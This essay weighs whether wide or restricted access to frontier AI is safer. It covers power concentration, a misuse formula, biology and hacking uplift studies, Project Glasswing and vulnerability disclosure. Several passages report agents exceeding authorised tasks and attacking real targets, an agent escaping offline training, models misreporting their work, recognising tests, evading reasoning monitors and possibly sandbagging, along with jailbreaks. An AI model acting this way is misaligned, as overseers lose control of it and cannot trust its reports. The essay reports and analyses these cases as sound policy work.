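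Outside audits are another way to check an AI company's power. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security systems that Anthropic uses for its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that he found several new vulnerabilities. No number of subscribers could have found them, because subscribers have no access to those systems. But audits are a weak check if the company can refuse them, just as wide access is if the company can close accounts, so auditors would need a legal right of entry.

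Several developers of similar strength could also check one another, and if one cut off a customer, that customer could switch to another. The main risk is that developers neglect safety to keep up with their rivals. One developer might also pull ahead if small leads grow as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) notes that democracies already coexist with great inequalities of wealth and influence, and calls it delusional to expect them to restrain the AI companies. That goes too far. Democracies have not equalised wealth, but they have often removed officials who broke the law, which is closer to what preventing a coup requires. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* raises a more serious objection to relying on political institutions, which is that any group in control of superintelligence would be strong enough to ignore them. If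 so, courts and legislatures have to settle who commands such a system before anyone has it. Wide access has the same problem, though, because a group that could ignore a supreme court could also cut off everyone else's access.

### Could concentrated control be the lesser danger?

Seth Herd argued on the forum LessWrong in 2026 that it could. His essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, grew out of a debate with another user, cousin_it, who defended the more common view that rule by a few people with obedient AI would probably be terrible.

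Herd believes that most people, including most powerful people, wish others more good than harm. He argues that past rulers did terrible things mainly because they wanted more wealth, feared being overthrown or were badly informed. He gives the example of a Soviet party chief who promised Khrushchev to triple his region's meat production and had so many animals slaughtered that production was crippled for years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have an honest adviser, no rivals to fear and no need for anyone's labour, and could make everybody rich at almost no cost to himself. Herd expects that most people in this position would become better over the decades, and he puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%.

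Herd thinks wide distribution would be more dangerous once AI can invent weapons and build stronger AI. People would then have to hope that defence beats attack in every field. Preventing attacks would require such close surveillance of computers and workshops that the watchers would hold concentrated power. Suppose each of 100 people with such a system has a 1% chance of using it to devastating effect. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is about 63%, compared with 1% for a single holder. But this assumes that one attacker can succeed against the other 99. If their AI improves defence as fast as the attacker's improves attack, they can reliably stop her, and having more holders makes everyone safer. Herd doubts that defence would keep up, and neither side has much evidence.

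His claim is narrower than his title suggests, because it covers only AI that could threaten humanity's existence. He thinks spreading today's open-weight models widely probably makes the world safer. He would prefer that nobody build superintelligence until people understand it better. He also considers a small cooperative group safer than one ruler, and would like the public to direct that group. He and the supporters of equal access hardly disagree about the access people should have now.

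One commenter replied that Herd had only shown that powerful people hurt others for modest gains, which is what most evil consists of. Herd answered that a little more empathy than sadism is enough when generosity requires no sacrifice. He attributes King Leopold II's atrocities in the Congo to greed for rubber, but Leopold's unchecked power there may also explain them. Leopold was also king of Belgium, where a constitution and a parliament limited him, and he did nothing comparable to the Belgians. An unchecked ruler who no longer wanted rubber might still want obedience, worship or a uniform religion, and nobody could refuse him.

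Herd's probabilities also deserve little weight. No ruler has ever had secure and absolute power, so he has no past cases to base them on, and he admits that his guesses are unreliable. He says that everything he knows about Russian serfdom, his longest historical example, comes from asking two AI models. He also concedes that leaders attract flatterers and may tell their AI to flatter them. Even he puts the risk of a very bad outcome at between 1% and 10%, and such an outcome might be impossible to undo.

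The most damaging reply concerns misaligned AI. Herd favours concentration partly because someone is more likely to build a misaligned system if more people hold advanced AI, and he would otherwise be undecided. But a commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that a person who uses AI to seize power has to trust it during the coup, and cannot easily use other people to keep it under control. A coup would therefore make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself. A government that lawfully gained control of superintelligence, and had many people supervising the system, would run less of this risk, but power would also be much less concentrated than under the single ruler Herd describes.

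## When does wider access make serious harm more likely?

Most people who get a stronger AI model will never try to do serious harm with it. Opponents of wide access accept this but argue that a billion users will include enough people who would. Whether they are right depends on how many such people there are, how often safeguards stop them, and how much a model helps them.

### The misuse argument as a calculation

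The argument can take the form of a product of four numbers:

expected successful attacks = *N* × *q* × *s* × *u*

Here *N* is the number of users, *q* is the share of them who would attempt serious harm in a given year, and *s* is the chance that safeguards fail to stop one of these people. The model's uplift, *u*, is how much it adds to that person's chance of success, so if the chance rises from 2% to 3%, *u* is 0.01. The formula counts only attacks that succeed because of the model.

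Suppose a company offers a model to a billion people, and one in ten million of them, or 100 people, would attempt serious harm. If safeguards fail one time in ten, ten of them get the model's help. With an uplift of 0.01, the expected number of extra attacks is 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. If the company instead removes the safeguards but gives the model to only 10,000 vetted users, the expected number is 0.00001 a year, or one every 100,000 years, even if vetting does not lower *q*, the share of users who would attempt serious harm. The table adds three variations, and all its numbers are invented.

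| Release | *N* | *q* | *s* | *u* | Extra attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, with safeguards | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Vetted users, no safeguards | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Public, with safeguards ten times better | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Public, with a more helpful model | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
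| Vetted users, with ten attackers among them | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The difference in risk between the first two rows comes mostly from the number of users. Going from a billion users to 10,000 divides *N* by 100,000, while removing the safeguards only multiplies *s* by ten. The public release would be as safe as the vetted one only if its safeguards failed for no more than one attacker in 100,000. The vetted release would be as dangerous as the public one if one approved user in a thousand were an attacker, which might happen if attackers apply for approval or take over approved accounts.

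But *N* is also the only one of the four numbers a company knows. Its guesses for *q* and *u* could each be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and together those errors would change the result as much as choosing one release over the other. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting attacks.

It also leaves out how bad an attack would be. If each attack killed ten people, the public release would cause one expected death a year for a billion users, and the benefits of wide access would almost certainly outweigh that. If each killed a million, the release would cause 100,000 expected deaths a year, or one for every 10,000 users, and few uses of a chatbot save lives at that rate. The misuse argument is strong only for models that could help someone do harm on a very large scale.

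Multiplying averages can also underestimate the risk, because the most persistent attackers may also be the most skilled. Suppose ten of the 100 attackers always get past the safeguards and gain an uplift of 0.1, while the other ninety never do and would gain nothing if they did. The average values of *s* and *u* are still 0.1 and 0.01, but the expected number of attacks is 1 a year, instead of the 0.1 we get by multiplying the averages.

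Safeguards can also fail for everyone at once. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, announced an automated way to generate "universal jailbreaks", which defeat safeguards across many kinds of request, even on the best defended systems. An *s* of 0.1 could mean that one attacker in ten gets through on any given day, or that the safeguards hold for most of the year and then fail for everybody for five weeks. The expected number of attacks is the same, but in the second case they come close together, which makes it harder for hospitals and police to cope.

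The formula also omits defence. If defenders stop nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, 0.1 falls to 0.01, and wide access may itself help them. Finally, *u* depends on what else an attacker can use. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Restricting a frontier model may therefore only delay the uplift by several months, though that can be long enough to fix the weaknesses the model would expose.

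### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if a technology gave nearly everyone a very large uplift. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

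Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could have made an atomic bomb from common household materials. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his scenario, other physicists would have made the same discovery, so governments could not have kept it secret for long, and governments could not have confiscated all the materials. He expects that many cities would have been destroyed by extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen.

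Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

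Wide access to AI matters most for what Bostrom calls Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which a technology makes mass destruction too easy for individuals or small groups. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. That would be more than 8,000 people worldwide, and would make *q* ten times as high as in the calculation above.

Bostrom also estimates that halving the residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5–10%. Nobody knows in advance whether it would take one attacker or 100,000 to devastate civilisation, so he suggests treating each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers reduces it by only 0.3 of a power of ten. If the possibilities span five powers of ten, that would prevent devastation in about 6% of cases (0.3 divided by 5). The same reasoning applies to halving the number of users. Cutting users from a billion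 to 10,000 would reduce the risk much more, because it is a reduction of five powers of ten.

Bostrom sees some value in restricting access early. Screening the few people who can use a dangerous technology could make a real difference while it still requires special equipment or expertise, as it may at first, and could allow time for other measures. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that people cannot buy their own machines. Hosting a model instead of publishing its weights is similar to providing synthesis as a service instead of selling the machines.

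Restrictions would not hold forever, so Bostrom's general solution is much more drastic, combining strong global governance with policing good enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year.

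In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with guns, germs, planes or computers. The lack of such data is evidence against a steadily rising danger, but weaker evidence against a sudden black ball, which would leave no trend before it appeared. Hanson also warns against designing policy around very unlikely extremes, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law.

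Another objection is that these measures could do more harm than they prevent. Surveillance on that scale would concentrate power, as Herd observed, and heavy policing might radicalise people and so enlarge the residual. Bostrom acknowledges serious arguments against such measures but deliberately leaves them aside. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

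In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replies to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had argued that a balance of power is the foundation of safety. Wroe compares this to arming everyone on Earth in the hope that the good people will outshoot the bad. He notes that nuclear strategists found stability hard to achieve with two main players, and wide access would have 8.3 billion. The comparison is unfair because people mostly use AI for ordinary work, and Wroe himself says that AI is not just a weapon and that the world should want equitable distribution. Wroe's better point is that Zuckerberg exempted biological threats from his own argument. If even a prominent supporter of wide access makes that exception, the disagreement is partly about which abilities are dangerous enough to need an exception.

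### Evidence from a biology laboratory

In December 2025 AISI reported that frontier models had far surpassed the 38% that people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored on its written biology questions. It added that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the help a PhD researcher gives in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices can put that knowledge to use. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave half of them frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The others had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The models ran without safety classifiers (filters that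 detect dangerous requests), so the trial is much stronger evidence about *u* than about *s*.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

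So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. For the three core tasks together, their pooled model put the AI group's success rate at 1.32 times the internet group's, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, that ratio gives a best guess of about two extra percentage points, but anything from two points fewer to nine points more would fit the data. In the hypothetical public release, an uplift of nine points would mean 0.9 extra attacks a year instead of 0.1.

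But *u* is probably much smaller for a real attack by a novice. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. If a novice's real chance of success is one in 10,000, multiplying it by 1.32 adds only about three in 100,000.

The trial may also understate the danger. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. Novices may be unable to tell a wrong answer from a right one. Someone with real training could do this much better, so the results are weak evidence of what a malicious biologist could do with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using them as a worst-case estimate, partly because the models have since improved.

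It is less clear how much models have improved in biology. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, one level below its top rating of "Critical". Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model's results fell slightly on the biological tests for the High level and improved slightly on those for the Critical level. He worries that models may recognise such tests and deliberately underperform.

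### Evidence from hacking tests

Hacking needs no laboratory, and a model can do much of the work itself, but a trial found that the models of 2025 gave people only limited help. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND commissioned by AISI, tested 157 people on three complete attacks against practice systems, with AI tools for half of them. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, and most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

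AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. If so, access could raise *q* as well as *u*, because people who would once have given up at the start might go on to attempt an attack. Safeguards also slowed some participants down. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of that group had to follow up at least three times.

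Tests of newer models working alone give a very different impression. AISI measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May 2026, estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had beaten the trend. This is close to the data series that Hanson asked for, though it measures success on test tasks, not damage done. It also depends heavily on six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, which the newest models nearly always complete.

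AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved both of AISI's ranges, succeeding in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other. These networks were small and undefended, and the model started inside them. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to the Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

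Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of the test's important limits. The range had automated protection but no security team watching it. One of its usual protections was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Unlike most modern companies, the simulated one used no cloud services. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who says the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards its findings as a minimum, because larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

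AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, which is the most important limit on what the results show about access. The results therefore describe what a vetted user without safeguards, or an attacker who gets past them, might be able to do. The public product is less dangerous to the extent that its safeguards work, and that can change with each release. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2's refusals easier to get around than before, and that adjusting them only partly fixed the problem.

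AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But if a model can carry out a whole attack alone, its user needs almost no skill, and a novice's uplift could come close to the model's success rate. Hacking also attracts many more people than mass murder, because it pays. If *q* is one in 100,000 and *s* and *u* are both 0.1 (all invented values), a billion users would produce 100 extra attacks a year. Most of these would presumably cause financial losses rather than deaths. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but doesn't say how much difference the AI made.

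Biological misuse could cause enormous harm, but there is little sign so far that models give novices much practical help with it. The evidence that models can help with hacking is much stronger, though the typical harm is smaller. A company could respond by restricting its models' hacking abilities more tightly than their other abilities and keeping strict biological safeguards as a precaution. It could do both without withholding the whole model from the public.

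### When the user's intentions don't matter

This assumes that the model does what its user wants. A misaligned model can cause harm even when its user doesn't want it to, so *q* drops out of the calculation. The risk then depends on how many tasks people give the model, how often it goes beyond what they authorised, and what it has the power to do.

In July 2026, while running a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. According to the technical report, which Willison quotes on his blog, the attempts were unsuccessful and there was no known harm. Eight per cent of runs is a high rate, but these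 agents had been told to solve a hacking challenge, and the rate should be far lower for someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

Even if agents very rarely go beyond what users authorise, the harm could matter under wide access. Suppose a billion people each give an agent one task a day. If one task in a million goes beyond what the user authorised, and one in a thousand of those does serious harm, a serious incident will happen every day. Vetting users does not change either rate. With 10,000 vetted users who each run 1,000 tasks a day, a serious incident would still happen about every 100 days, and each incident might be worse, because a bank or a power company can give its agents more powerful tools than a student can.

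Failures of this kind may also happen at the same time. People's intentions vary, but every copy of a model has the same weights, so a situation that leads one copy to misbehave is likely to affect the others similarly. Bostrom's list of vulnerabilities includes a technology with a hidden flaw that causes unintended devastation. A badly misaligned model in a billion homes would be a plausible example.

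Testing before release cannot rule out rare failures. If a model misbehaves in one task in a million, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 1% chance of seeing it. Three million tasks would give a 95% chance, and 10,000 users running ten tasks a day each would reach that number in a month. This is a reason to widen access in stages, and for the first users, number and variety matter more than trustworthiness. Staged access helps only if someone notices the failures, which is harder when a model gives false reports of its own work.

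Artificial tests may also miss problems that appear in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A misaligned model can do harm before it has any customers, so restricting access does not remove the danger. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline during training reached a public chatbot on the internet. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

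### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Eight days later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the company's tests found that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and was more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it told users about its work.

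Mint adds that the model had become better at persisting with difficult tasks. That persistence may also have made it more likely to carry on without permission. OpenAI had designed it to handle long tasks with little human involvement, where a user would be least likely to notice it doing so.

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra from all customers was based on the model, not on who would use it. In June, by contrast, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to approved customers, so access depended on who was asking. Approval would have done little to solve the problem with Astra, because an honest hospital would have had the same model as a criminal and might have trusted its reports more. Holding Astra back from everyone also gave no customer an advantage over the others, so a supporter of equal access has much less reason to object to it than to a list of approved buyers. The customers who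 went without the model were also the first people it might have misled.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers therefore waited only about two to seven weeks, depending on when in October the company would have released the earlier model. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

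The new model did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI's system card, again as Mowshowitz quotes it, says that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. Perhaps GPT-6.1 was considerably worse, or perhaps OpenAI decided that customers would tolerate a milder form of the fault. Outsiders would need comparable test results for both models to tell which.

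## When does wider access make people safer?

A model that can help a criminal break into a hospital's network can also help the hospital's software supplier find the weakness first. Supporters of wide access think it can make people safer in four ways. Defenders can repair weaknesses before attackers use them, outside researchers can find faults that a developer missed, and society can learn to cope with AI by living with it. Companies and countries that can use a rival's best model may also feel less need to race to build their own. There is much evidence about the first of these effects and almost none about the last.

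### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could search for flaws in important software. Members of the programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

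Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Repairs have lagged far behind discoveries. The May figures below come from a copy of Anthropic's public dashboard posted by Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
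| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |

In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably covers only the flaws somebody has fixed. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Many of the reports are also recent, so the 12% should rise. But a patch protects nobody until people install it, and the dashboard does not track installations.

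VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an audit by the security researcher Patrick Garrity, is much harsher. Garrity found only 217 fixes in the detailed ledger behind the dashboard. He also traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited just two of them, which he takes as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. That inference is weak, because attackers would also have exploited few of the flaws if defenders had fixed them first. His evidence of wasted effort is better. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review.

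It is also unclear how much the defenders needed Mythos. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that it is better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic's figures offer some indirect support. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. These may have been easier flaws, and Glasswing's count of 629 fixes excludes those its members made in their own products. Still, the comparison suggests that whether the person told about a flaw can repair it matters more than which model found it. A similar open-source effort by the security firm Trail of Bits has merged 466 fixes from 2,036 reports, or 23%.

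### Outside the programme

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, warned organisations outside Glasswing to expect a flood of patches. It said in a memo that attackers would benefit disproportionately because current patching routines "were not built for this environment", according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026).

In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the best tools. If that means 200,000, the programme had reached about one in a thousand. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a different kind of access.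 Customers on its Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, but they can't give the model other instructions. This looks like a sensible compromise, since most defenders want patches and don't need to discuss hacking with the model.

Two flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, show what can happen to everybody else. This case involved OpenAI's defence programme, not Anthropic's. According to OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026), the security firm Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August, after using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A second firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaws with models from OpenAI and Google. PHP's developers released a patch on 21 October, 71 days after the first report.

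The flaws did not stay secret that long. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patch. Someone then leaked the flaws' catalogue numbers, and Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, according to an account that Willison quotes. Within hours of the official announcement, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, was detecting millions of attempted attacks. Hospitals and governments in Europe took sites offline.

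The damage seems to have been small, at least at first. The PHP Foundation said it had seen no successful attacks by 24 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Cloudflare had switched on protection about nine hours before the announcement, including for its free customers. But Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73% of PHP installations run versions that no longer receive support. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

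### A three-month head start

How much a head start helps depends on how long patching takes. Suppose software companies get a new model at the start of January, and attackers get an equally good one at the start of April. Each group finds the same flaws as soon as it gets its model. A flaw is dangerous from the day attackers can find it until the fix is running on the machine they want to attack.

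| Time to patch | Fix in place | Months exposed | Months exposed if both sides start in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | Start of March | 0 | 2 |
| Eight months | Start of September | 5 | 8 |

A company is exposed for the time it takes to patch minus its head start, or not at all if the head start is longer. The head start therefore removes the danger entirely for a company that patches quickly, and removes three of the eight months of exposure for one that patches slowly. Patching a month faster would reduce the slow company's exposure as much as another month of exclusive access would, without keeping the model from anyone.

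The table assumes that every fix arrives on the last day. If the slow company's fixes arrive evenly over the eight months, it repairs three-eighths of the flaws before April, and the average flaw is exposed for about 1.6 months instead of four.

Patches can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Suppose a supplier releases a fix at the start of March and a hospital installs it at the start of September. Attackers can learn of the flaw from the patch before they have the model, so the hospital is vulnerable for six months. That is still better than the eight months it would have been vulnerable if attackers and defenders had both started using the model in April. But if attackers would probably never have found the flaw without the patch, releasing it early would have created most of the hospital's risk.

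Real head starts may be a little longer than three months. AISI's estimate for open-weight models is four to seven months, which would leave the slow company exposed for one to four months. But attackers don't have to wait for open weights if they can get past the safeguards on a hosted model. Repair times also vary. PHP's 71 days were close to the fast case for the people who write the software, but eight months is optimistic for the owner of an unsupported installation.

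### When disclosure helps attackers more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research that people could misuse helps attackers more than defenders. Most of its analysis also applies to releasing an AI model.

How much publishing a discovery helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The attackers it helps most are skilled enough to apply the discovery but not to make it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many more people will now work on it, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard that solution is to spread. Publication therefore favours attackers when they could not have made the discovery themselves and defenders have no easy remedy.

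Software is one of the best cases for disclosure. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it to millions of machines. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret helps less.

Biology favours defenders much less than software does. Knowing how to make a virus does not tell scientists how to protect people from it, and there is still no vaccine against HIV. Even when scientists can design a vaccine, they must test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. Defenders have to prepare for many possible pathogens, while an attacker needs only one. Three months of early access might let a browser maker fix its list of flaws, but it would do little for a health ministry. This is a good reason to treat a model's biological abilities more cautiously than its hacking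 abilities, even though the evidence of uplift is so far stronger for hacking.

Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss a researcher who showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Old software can be similarly hard to fix. A clinic whose website runs on an abandoned version of PHP can't just install the October patch; it has to upgrade to a supported version, which may break the site. So whether a flaw can be patched depends on who owns the machine as well as on the technology.

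They reject one common defence of openness, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and say a researcher should instead ask what policy she would want her whole field to follow. Anthropic predicted in June that many other developers would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. If each of them released its model because the others were about to, the prediction would be self-fulfilling. But the advice is demanding for AI companies, because a company that holds back alone gains little, so it works best where developers can coordinate.

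### Small hospitals, councils and poorer countries

A head start for large firms helps a small hospital when both depend on the same software. Anyone who updates Firefox gets Mozilla's 271 fixes, even if they have never heard of Mythos. The model also found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, a library in billions of devices, which would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have since patched the flaw. Anthropic's list of published flaws includes a serious one in DHIS2, the open-source system that health ministries in dozens of low- and middle-income countries use for their records. A ministry that installs the update would benefit from that discovery without any AI access of its own.

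Small organisations struggle to meet that condition. One release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. If a council's only IT employee normally spends 20 hours a month testing and installing patches, a fivefold increase would take 100 hours, and she would have to postpone many of them. Those patches are public, so attackers can study them. A programme that speeds up the discovery of flaws can therefore make her council less safe, at least for a while, even as it makes large firms safer. Local governments and poorer countries also use specialised software that no large firm relies on, so Glasswing's members may not have examined it.

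Giving the council its own account with a frontier model would not solve this, because the employee would have more flaws to read about but no more time. She would benefit more from suppliers that install updates for her, or from a service like the one Cloudflare extended to its non-paying customers. Non-profits can also do the work for many users at once. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes how the foundation, whose free software runs a large share of the world's web servers, used Mythos 5 to scan 230 of its code repositories in three days.

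Funding is starting to arrive. The Atlantic Council notes that seven technology companies put up $12.5 million in March to help open-source maintainers deal with the reports, and Anthropic announced $35 million in credits in August. But credits pay for more use of Claude, and PHP, which has one full-time employee, most obviously needs more staff.

### Outside researchers

Wider access also lets outsiders look for faults in the models themselves. In 2023, researchers led by Milad Nasr found that ChatGPT sometimes printed passages from its training data, including real contact details, when told to repeat a single word forever. They needed only the public product and about $200 of queries. A developer's own testers might never have tried such an odd prompt.

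Such research can be legally risky, since companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards. A researcher who finds a fault may lose her account or face a lawsuit. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers run disclosure programmes with a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. It also proposes a standard form for reporting faults and a way to send one report to every affected developer, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

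The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes some way towards this. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give suitable independent evaluators free access to their most capable public models, with some exceptions, and not to retaliate against those who test responsibly. The code is voluntary, and companies have considerable say over which evaluators count as suitable.

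In 2026 Anthropic let approved security professionals work with fewer safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program. This helps people who test networks for a living. It is less useful to someone who wants to publish an embarrassing result about Claude, because Anthropic decides who is approved.

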